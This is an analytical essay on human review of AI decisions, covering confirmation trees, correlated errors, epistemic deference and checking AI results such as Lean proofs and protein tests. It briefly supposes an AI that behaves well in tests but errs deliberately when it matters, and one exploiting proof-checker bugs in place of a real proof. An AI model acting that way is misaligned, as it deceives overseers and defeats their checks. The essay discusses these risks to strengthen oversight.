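A live trial could also turn out differently from these calculations. The second person in the tree would know that every case they received was disputed, and might take more care than the people in the datasets, who were judging ordinary cases. The first person might take less care, knowing that the AI's answer could trigger a second look. An organisation could mix some agreed cases into the second person's queue, so that they couldn't tell which cases were disputed. This would also show how many of those agreed answers were wrong.

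### Why the tree caught fewer of the AI's errors

The result is less favourable if human oversight is meant to catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people who received the AI's advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, and in those cases the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people.

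The difference comes from how each method settles disagreements:

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Right with a separate second human | Right with an advised human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first human wrong | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| AI wrong, first human right | 13% | 47% | 80% |

When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person in the tree rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. People who received the AI's advice kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time.

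Advised people mostly kept their own answers, though they were somewhat more willing to give way to good advice than to bad. They kept their answer even in 66 per cent of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, so the 80 per cent doesn't mean they were good at recognising the AI's errors. In at least two of the datasets, people had answered before they saw the advice, which may have made them more stubborn, as it seems to have done with the veterinary radiologists.

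That stubbornness lowers accuracy. If the humans and AI in the worked example settled their disagreements at these rates, the advised humans would be right in about 84.5 per cent of cases, less often than the AI alone. They could match the tree's 92.8 per cent by, for example, accepting 90 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them and rejecting 57.5 per cent of the wrong advice. The people in the datasets were much worse than that at telling good advice from bad.

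In other settings, people change their answers much more readily. The doctors in the heart-sound trial gave up many correct first answers, and the analysts who worked with Anthropic's agent often abandoned their earlier positions. Using separate opinions might catch more of the AI's errors than relying on people like these after they have seen its advice, although nobody has tested the tree on them.

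An organisation has to decide how much worse it is to let through an AI's error than to leave a human's uncorrected. The percentages in the table imply that, in every 1,000 cases, the tree gets about 78 more right where the AI is right and about 43 fewer where the AI is wrong. (The net gain of 35, or 3.5 percentage points, is a little below the pooled gain of 4.45 points, which comes from a different statistical model.) The tree would therefore do more harm than good if an AI's error were about twice as harmful as a human's. Using the overall accuracy figures for cases where the AI was right and wrong, the threshold is nearer three times.

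For one patient, a missed cancer is equally bad whoever missed it. But an AI can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a radiologist's recurring mistake affects only that radiologist's patients. If the review is meant to find such mistakes in the AI, the 47 per cent matters more than the average accuracy.

The tree does make it easier to notice that an AI has failed altogether. If the AI in the worked example suddenly got every case wrong, the tree's accuracy would fall to 64 per cent, below the 80 per cent that one person would achieve alone. But the share of cases needing a second person would jump from 26 to 80 per cent, so the organisation would probably find out within a day.

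### When two judges make the same mistakes

Judges have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong about the same cases. A blurred image or an unusual growth may mislead both a person and an AI, even if neither has seen the other's answer. In the disagreements in the ten datasets, the second person was right 71 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 47 per cent when it was wrong. If the errors had been independent, the two rates would have been equal.

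Correlated errors make agreement less informative. With the same accuracies as before, 80 per cent for the human and 90 per cent for the AI, the first two opinions could overlap to different degrees:

| Cases both get wrong | Cases in which they disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 2.7% |
| 6% | 18% | 7.3% |
| 10% (the human shares every AI error) | 10% | 11.1% |

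In the last row, one agreed answer in nine is wrong, compared with one in 37 in the first. The second person also has less work to do, so a manager who watched only the number of disagreements might think the procedure was improving.

An auditor can test whether the human's and the AI's errors are independent by using cases whose right answers are known. If the human is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and the AI in 10 per cent, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 2 per cent, or 20 cases in 1,000. If both are wrong in 60 of the 1,000, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. The auditor needs the human's unaided answer in every case, which the tree already records.

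Humans and AIs can also make the same mistakes for reasons other than the difficulty of a case. An AI trained on radiologists' past decisions can learn their mistakes. A doctor and an AI may also rely on the same laboratory result, and if someone mixed up the samples, both will be wrong however carefully the hospital keeps their opinions apart.

Shared evidence causes a further problem if the doctor sees the AI's answer. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of having a disease, and a positive test multiplies the odds by nine, raising the chance to 50 per cent. If the AI's recommendation rests entirely on the same test, it adds no new evidence. But a doctor who treats it as new evidence multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 90 per cent.

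In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use the term "correlation neglect" for ignoring the overlap between what a person knows and what an AI knows. In their mathematical model, the person and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of information. When the overlap is small, even a person who ignores it gains from the AI. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because counting the shared evidence twice does more harm than the AI's added information does good. When the overlap is large, having the AI advise the person is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

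Their model also suggests that a better AI isn't necessarily more independent. If it keeps drawing on the same sources, the share of its information that the person already has stays roughly constant as the AI improves. To get a more independent opinion, a hospital might do better to give the AI different evidence, such as the patient's earlier scans, than to buy a more accurate version that looks at the same image.

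The tree avoids the arithmetic mistake because no one combines the two opinions. But it has a cruder form of the same weakness, because it treats every agreement as final regardless of how much the two judges have in common.

### Several signatures from one model

Correlated errors are a greater danger when several people use the same AI. Suppose a ministry asks three analysts to evaluate a farm subsidy separately, and all three recommend ending it. If each worked with the same AI and mostly accepted its suggestions, the ministry has something closer to one opinion than three, even if the analysts never conferred.

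Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent in Anthropic's trial 123 times without instructing it to favour particular options, and it made the same five choices in 91 per cent of those runs. If it had picked at random between the two options each time, any particular set of five choices would have come up in about 3 per cent of runs. If three analysts had each started their own session, there would therefore have been about a 75 per cent chance that all three agents made those same five choices.

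People who analyse the same data without AI can differ much more. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 research teams whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not, largely because they chose different but defensible methods. If all 29 teams had used the same AI agent, they might have agreed, and readers could not have known how much the answer depended on the choice of method.

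The 91 per cent figure comes from one agent and one task, and users who describe a task in their own words may get more varied suggestions. Competent analysts might favour the same five options, so the figure doesn't show that the agent chose badly. But the analysts' agreement doesn't show that the options are good.

According to IT之家, the researchers warn that teams using one model with the same default preferences could produce a "false consensus", which could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews in particular. For example, a company might have several people check whether its new model is safe, each with help from the same AI. In a separate post on economic research, Anthropic raises the same concern about science, where an AI's characteristic choices of method could shape what people believe about the economy and society.

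Giving each reviewer a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers to the same test questions. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

An organisation that relies on several approvals should record which AI each person used and whether they saw its output before deciding. For example, if one of the two people who must verify a face match under the EU AI Act compared the faces before seeing the system's result, their agreement would be stronger evidence that the match is correct, without requiring more staff.

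## Whether the standard fails once the AI is better than the reviewer

Keeping a reviewer's judgement separate from the AI's makes sense only if that judgement can improve the result. Suppose that a radiologist is right about 80 per cent of mammograms and an AI about 97 per cent. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
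|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 776 | 24 |
| Radiologist wrong | 194 | 6 |

A strict version of the ability test would let the radiologist accept a conclusion only if they could have reached it without the AI. They would then have to reject the AI's answer in the 194 cases that only the AI got right. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting one answer means giving the other, so the hospital would end up with 800 right answers, the same as without the AI. Even a perfect AI wouldn't raise that number. The objection to counterfactual independence is therefore that it limits accuracy to the reviewer's own and rules out the most useful advice, since a hospital buys an AI for the cases its staff would get wrong.

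A generous reading of "could" raises the cap but does not remove it. Under that reading, a radiologist who missed a cancer could accept the AI's answer because they might have found the cancer on a better day. But if the AI detects some cancers from patterns that no radiologist can see, the standard still rules out accepting those answers.

The objection applies only where the AI is better than the reviewer, and an organisation has to measure whether it is. It didn't apply to the bail judge in Dane County, who did better than the risk tool.

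### When a human tie-breaker stops helping

A single reviewer with the final say is the worst case. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a second human decides the case when the first human and the AI disagree. This can outperform both the humans and the AI, but only up to a point.

The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both humans reject it. If the AI was wrong, they have corrected an error, and if it was right, they have introduced one. With h again standing for each human's accuracy and a for the AI's, the shares of cases that the humans correct and spoil are

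corrected = h²(1 − a)

spoiled = (1 − h)²a

The tree improves on the AI alone only if it corrects more than it spoils, which means

a < h² ÷ (h² + (1 − h)²)

| Accuracy of each human | The tree helps only if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

An AI that is right 97 per cent of the time is more likely to be right than two radiologists who contradict it, if each radiologist is right 80 per cent of the time and they judge independently. Each radiologist has odds of 4 to 1 of being right, so when they agree their combined odds are 16 to 1. The AI's odds are about 32 to 1, which makes it about twice as likely to be right as the two radiologists.

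In 1,000 cases, the two radiologists would correct about 19 of the AI's 30 errors but overturn about 39 of its 970 right answers. Accuracy would fall from 97.0 to 95.0 per cent, even though the hospital would have paid for 1,218 human readings.

A hospital could instead require three radiologists to agree before they overrule the AI. Their combined odds would be 64 to 1, and accuracy would rise to 97.8 per cent. So less accurate people can improve on a more accurate AI if enough of them have to agree. The number needed grows as the AI improves.

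These results assume that answers are yes or no, humans are equally accurate, and errors are independent and equally serious. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If two radiologists who are each wrong in 20 per cent of cases are both wrong in 10 per cent, instead of the 4 per cent that independence implies, the break-even point drops from 94.1 to 87.5 per cent. Adding a third radiologist also helps less if all three tend to miss the same cancers.

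Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested the tree on six sets of recorded decisions about skin cancer, faked videos, world events and rearrest. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but less accurate than the machine alone. The tree did worse than the machine even on rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than people, and even though the researchers had set the machine's threshold for a "yes" at the level that made the tree most accurate. In five of the six sets, people's answers resembled each other more than they resembled the machine's, so a second person often repeated the first one's mistake. An organisation that relied on the formula alone would probably keep the human check for too long.

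### People with AI against the better of the two

AI systems now match and sometimes beat experts at some kinds of medical diagnosis, at forecasting world events and at detecting misinformation, as Berger and colleagues note in their study comparing the tree with AI advice. Most organisations respond by giving people the AI's advice. Many experiments have tested whether a person with AI advice does better than the stronger of the two working alone.

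A 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where two of its three authors work. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, the combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

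Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

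The true shortfall may be somewhat smaller. Picking whichever partner scored higher in each experiment favours the one that got lucky, especially if the two are about equally good. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. But the two analyses agree, and the first shows a large gap between the groups. Where the AI is better at a task, an average organisation would decide more accurately by using it alone than by having people decide with its advice.

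In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi explain when people can beat this average. Suppose a person always keeps an answer that they and the AI agree on. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person improves on it only by being right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. This is because each override replaces the AI's answer with the opposite one, so it gains or loses exactly one right answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2024) that when the AI is always right, overruling it can only do harm.

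Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. The last column below is calculated from their counts. An override here means the doctor kept a first answer that the AI contradicted.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
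| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Doctors using the AI outperformed it only in the last three studies, where they were already better than it on their own. The spinal result comes from only 288 decisions, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

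Judging by Campagner and colleagues' own counts, the doctors in the other four studies fell short of the AI mainly because they rejected good advice. When the AI contradicted their first answers, they kept 86 per cent of the correct ones and 66 per cent of the wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues call the failure a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but doctors who kept their correct answers were still correcting the AI.

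Doctors might learn which advice to reject if they found out how their cases ended. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that participants learned the right answer after each case in only ten. When people had explanations from the AI but no such feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 better, although the credible interval runs from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so the difference could have other causes. If feedback does help, a radiologist who waits years to learn about a missed cancer will benefit less than someone who gets an answer the same day.

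### The philosophical case for deferring

Philosophers were debating whether to rely on better judges long before AI raised the question. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, but he had never collected the evidence and lacked the training to assess much of it. Instead, he had good reasons to think that other people had good reasons for believing it. He argued that someone who insisted on independence in everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He wrote that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and make their own diagnosis.

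Joseph Raz made a more exact argument about political authority, which Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the Track Record Argument. Suppose you make up your own mind first and then, if a better judge disagrees, give that judge's answer extra weight. When the extra weight changes your mind, you make mistakes at the better judge's rate, but when you still disagree, you do so at your own higher rate. Raz concluded that you can match the better judge only by letting their judgement replace yours entirely.

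In the radiologist's case, deferring to the AI only some of the time can lead to many more errors than always deferring. The radiologist and the AI disagree in 218 cases, and the AI is right in 194 of them. If the radiologist kept their own answer in a random half of these cases, they would replace 97 of the AI's right answers with wrong ones and correct only 12 of its errors.

Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from obeying to believing. In her view, an authority's word gives a person a "preemptive" reason, one that replaces their other reasons instead of being added to them. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that such an authority can be an object or even a strategy, so an AI could qualify.

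Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75 per cent of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats learn to predict green every time, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People predict green about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right in only 62.5 per cent of trials if they can't tell which flash is coming. Reviewers who reject a tenth of an AI's recommendations because the AI is wrong a tenth of the time would make the same mistake.

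### Advice as evidence

Raz's argument assumes there is no other relevant information, but a reviewer often has some. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, and an observer who knows the man has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, however good its record is.

The first of Lackey's two objections to treating experts as authorities is that people may choose an authority by standards they learned from it. A cult member can sincerely judge that the cult's teachings are more reliable than their own thinking, because the cult shaped how they think. The intensive-care doctor whose sense of danger developed around an AI's alerts is in a milder version of this position, and isn't well placed to judge whether the alerts are reliable.

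Her second objection is that a person who has set aside all their own reasons has no grounds for rejecting an outrageous claim. Her example is a pastor who tells a trusting churchgoer that women are morally inferior to men. A pharmacist who had fully deferred to an AI would also have no grounds for rejecting a dose 100 times too high.

Lackey proposes thinking of experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh against other evidence. A reviewer who weighs it correctly will defer in nearly every routine case, because the AI's answer has odds of 32 to 1 in its favour and the radiologist's ordinary reading has odds of only 4 to 1 against it. But if the radiologist notices that the AI analysed another patient's image, the AI's answer is no longer evidence about this patient. The two views differ over such exceptions, and the adviser view handles them better. Its weakness is practical, since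 the doctors in the four studies above weighed advice badly.

Weighing also explains why agreement should raise confidence. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that Zagzebski's view has particular trouble with cases where a person and an authority already agree. In the radiologist's example, the radiologist and the AI agree in 782 cases and are right in 776 of them (99.2 per cent). Setting aside the radiologist's reasons would leave confidence in those answers at 97 per cent, which is too low. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) agrees with Zagzebski that an authority's word replaces one's own reasons, but denies that belief works like political obedience in other respects.

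Even if Raz and Zagzebski are right about what an individual should believe, they don't give a hospital a reason to employ a reviewer who defers to the AI. Such a reviewer would be right in 97 per cent of cases, but so would the AI alone, and the reviewer's signature would add no more than the agreement of Goldman's guru-followers. If a hospital wants its radiologists to defer, it should stop presenting their approval as a safeguard.

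Deferring to a better AI would still require independent judgement somewhere else. Hardwig observed that a chain of people relying on each other has to end with someone who has the evidence. For a mammogram AI, someone must have compared its answers with biopsies or later diagnoses. If the comparison used only the opinions of radiologists who had followed the AI, the 97 per cent figure would be meaningless.

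### Errors that average accuracy hides

An AI can be more accurate than its reviewers on average but less accurate on the cases where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose an AI checks 10,000 prescriptions and judges 99 per cent of them correctly. For 200 of them, a mistake could kill the patient, and 75 of the AI's 100 errors are among these. Pharmacists are right 80 per cent of the time on both the dangerous prescriptions and the ordinary ones. Suppose also that an ordinary error counts as one unit of harm and a dangerous one as 100, and that errors are again independent within each kind.

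| Who decides | Ordinary errors | Dangerous errors | Accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 25 | 75 | 99.0% | 7,525 |
| Tree for every prescription | 400 | 32 | 95.7% | 3,600 |
| Tree for the 200 dangerous ones, AI for the rest | 25 | 32 | 99.4% | 3,225 |

Using the tree for every prescription lowers accuracy by more than three points but cuts the harm by more than half. Using it only for the dangerous prescriptions is better on both measures and takes far less of the pharmacists' time. The hospital could do this if it knew which drugs were dangerous. If the AI's worst errors were scattered among prescriptions that looked ordinary, the hospital would have to check them all.

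However, high stakes alone don't justify the check. If the AI were also 99 per cent accurate on the 200 dangerous prescriptions, it would make two errors there, and the tree would make about nine. Requiring a human check would then lead to more deaths. An organisation therefore has to measure the accuracy of both the AI and the reviewers on the high-stakes cases alone.

A reviewer who is worse than the AI may fail on different cases, so their two judgements together can be more informative than either alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1 per cent of those who don't. If only one assessment is available and it flags the patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83.1 per cent, which could be enough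 to start treatment.

In their mathematical model, someone who combined the two opinions perfectly would always gain from having both. But if people keep counting shared evidence twice while the AI improves, the AI alone eventually does better than people using its advice, however little their information overlaps with the AI's. The reviewer's information is still useful at that point, but the double-counting adds more error than that information removes.

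Deliberate errors are a stronger reason for keeping independent judgement. An AI that someone had tampered with, or that had learned to pursue a different goal, could give right answers in every test and a wrong one when it mattered. A record of 99.9 per cent accuracy would then be weak evidence about the next important case, and the break-even formula wouldn't apply, because it covers only accidental errors. A reviewer who has formed a judgement from the original evidence is harder to mislead than one who starts from the AI's argument. But the reviewer still has to be able to detect the errors an attacker would choose, which may be much harder to spot than ordinary ones.

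### Values and answerability

"Better than the reviewer" has a clear meaning only if there is a right answer to compare with. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that experts are easiest to identify in fields where an independent check shows who gets things right, and that morality has no such check. A court can find out whether an AI predicts missed hearings better than a judge does, but it has no similar check for how likely a defendant must be to miss a hearing before jail is justified. The accuracy-cap objection doesn't apply to that part of the decision, because nobody can give a value for a.

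This argument supports having people judge values, but not necessarily having them judge every case. A legislature or a court could decide what level of risk justifies bail and let the AI estimate the risk for each defendant. How well this works depends on whether people can settle the values in advance. A person still has to judge cases that raise considerations nobody foresaw when writing the rule, such as a defendant who is the only carer of a sick child.

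The remaining defence is that people are owed a decision by someone answerable for it. Berger and colleagues give accountability as a reason for keeping humans involved, since a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. Many people also prefer that a human make decisions with serious personal consequences.

But this can lead to more errors. In the mammogram example, the tree gives about 20 more patients in every 1,000 a wrong result than the AI alone would. Those patients might prefer a correct diagnosis to a human one. A person refused asylum may reasonably see it differently, because the decision is an exercise of power over them as well as a finding of fact.

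A person can also be answerable for a conclusion they didn't reach unaided. A surgeon answers for an operation that relied on a laboratory's blood test, even though the surgeon couldn't have worked out the result without the laboratory. To be answerable, the surgeon needs the authority to stop, an explanation to give the patient, and a way to check a result that looks wrong.

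## Checking a conclusion one could not have reached

A surgeon who doubts a blood test can find out whether the result was right by sending a second sample to another laboratory, even without being able to do the chemistry. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, someone trying to factor 8,633 by testing the primes in order would not find a divisor until the twenty-fourth, 89, but anyone told that the answer is 89 × 97 can confirm it with a single multiplication.

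This difference suggests a revised ability test, in which the reviewer must be able to check the conclusion unaided, even if they couldn't have discovered it. "Unaided" means without the AI that produced the conclusion or another AI likely to share its mistakes. The reviewer may still use tools whose reliability people have established separately, such as a calculator. Where a good check exists, the reviewer can accept right answers they would never have found, so the revised standard avoids the objection that independence limits accuracy to the reviewer's own level.

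Some tasks have no separate check. A radiologist who looks at the mammogram again after seeing the AI's reading is repeating the original task. A biopsy is a separate check if the AI has found a suspicious region, but if it has found nothing, there is nothing to biopsy, and a missed cancer may take years to become apparent. A claim that something exists is usually easier to check than a claim that it doesn't, because one example is enough to prove it.

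### A counterexample anyone can test

The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Such a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point by a factor called the Jacobian determinant. The conjecture was that if this factor is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. No map can undo one that sends two different inputs to the same output, because a map gives only one result for each input.

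On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that disproves the conjecture in three dimensions. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Alpöge gave credit to Akhil Mathew, who had prompted the question, and to the AI system Claude Fable, whose work led to the map. With u standing for 1 + xy, the map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

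a = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm that two inputs give the same output:

| Input (x, y, z) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |

The rest of the check is confirming that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes more algebra but no new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the whole verification extremely quick in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new.

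Finding the map was harder than checking it. Its terms go up to the seventh degree, and a general polynomial of that degree in three variables has 120 coefficients. For the determinant to be constant, the coefficients of its 1,329 non-constant terms must all be zero. Tao concludes that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the map.

The check can also catch small mistakes. If someone copied the last minus sign in c as a plus, the second input would give 13 instead of 0. Tao used an AI chatbot to confirm several of his calculations, but his readers don't have to rely on it because they can repeat the arithmetic.

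However, checking the arithmetic shows a reviewer only that the conjecture is false, not why. The map looks to Tao like "a massive miracle" when it is presented as a bare formula, and most of his post is a geometric explanation that people worked out after the discovery. An official who owes someone reasons for a decision may not be able to accept a result and wait for the explanation, as a mathematician can.

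### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. There are infinitely many of these zeros, so no list of examples could prove the hypothesis. In November 2026 Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a mathematical argument. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take a person about 590 days.

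The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
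4. The proof is valid, according to several proof checkers written in different programming languages.

Software can do everything on this list except the first item. *The Twenty Lines*, a page on the website Artificial Wasteland, goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the release's main theorems. In two of the statements about related functions, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would let in zeros that make the statement false. The line about the Riemann hypothesis itself comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory and Lean have vetted it. A competent mathematician can therefore do the human part of the check without any idea how to prove the hypothesis.

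Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, shows how a statement can go wrong, using two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Anyone trying to prove it would soon discover this mistake. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true only because no such n exists, and Lean would accept the proof.

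The part that humans must check can also be much longer than twenty lines. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The post describes the fact that the proof works as the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

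Proof checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how AI models became very good at finding these bugs during 2026. Some people wondered whether an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being told to, but the possibility is one reason to use several checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

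Claude also wrote con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote it, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, under Breitner's close supervision. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Claude Code to run many of the checks. So Claude helped to find the proof, wrote a program that checked it and ran that program. This would be alarming if the others had simply taken Claude's word for each step. But Lean's official checker had verified the proof about con-leche, and older checkers, including nanoda and lean4lean, also accepted the Riemann proof, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them.

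### A sign error in three manuscripts

A traditional proof on paper can be checked in principle, but only if somebody follows every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model, about solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

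About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but these three did not. A reviewer who read only one of the dependent papers might have found every new step correct and still approved a false result. To check such a paper properly, the reviewer has to trace the results it takes from other papers. Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn within a day, but that count is little evidence of how many errors the others contain.

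Lean code doesn't always cover the claim in a paper's title either. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, but for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code did more, but a reviewer who signed off after seeing the Lean file would have approved a theorem that no machine had checked.

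### Proteins that bind or don't

Biologists often can't tell from a new protein's design whether it will work, but they can make the protein and test it. In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which includes laboratory tests of small proteins meant to attach to a target molecule, as many medicines do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their target, including at least one for each of the five targets.

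A reviewer asked to approve the designs one by one would have had to reject about nine in ten, and probably couldn't have identified which ones. A laboratory can find out by testing them. The failures use up time and materials but harm no one, so a tool that is usually wrong can still be valuable. A hospital couldn't use a diagnostic tool this way, because it would be testing the wrong diagnoses on patients.

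Anthropic had published a similar test in August. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, reports that Claude used existing design programs to produce candidate proteins, which two outside companies then made and measured. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets. The two tests' success rates aren't comparable because the targets and design tools differed. Vonk was more interested in who did the grading, since whoever commissions an AI agent's work usually grades it too.

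Measurements can also be wrong, and this matters more when successes are rare. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a laboratory test detects every protein that attaches but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of those that don't. If 35 of 322 designs tested positive, only about 20 would be real successes. Laboratories can estimate this error rate by including proteins known not to attach.

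A positive result in the laboratory doesn't show that a protein is safe or treats a disease. A reviewer also shouldn't confuse a laboratory test with a computer's prediction of its result. On the MotifBench benchmark, 43.7 per cent of the designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the shape requirements, compared with 27.8 per cent for the specialised model RFdiffusion. Those scores come from calculations, and 凤凰网 notes that experiments have yet to confirm them.

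### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Suppose an AI forecasts an 80 per cent chance that dockworkers will strike next month, and a shipping manager has to decide now whether to use another port. The manager can check some of the grounds for the forecast, such as whether the union has called a vote, but not the forecast itself.

Even knowing the outcome will help little in judging the forecast. If there is no strike, the AI may still have been right, because events with an 80 per cent chance fail to happen one time in five. Forecasters are usually scored over many questions. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The AI would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the workers went on strike and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they didn't, while someone who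 always answered "50 per cent" would score 0.25 every time.

A manager who cannot judge an AI's forecast directly can instead check how accurate its past forecasts were, but this takes a long record. If events that the AI rates at 80 per cent happen only 70 per cent of the time, an auditor would need about 140 of those forecasts, with known outcomes, to have a good chance of noticing. An AI that predicts next week's demand for containers could build up such a record within months. An AI that predicts the effect of a law over twenty years would build it up too late to be useful. The record may also stop applying when the company replaces the model.

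Some forecasts prevent their own check, as when a court jails a defendant because an AI predicts that he will miss his hearing.

### Judgement calls

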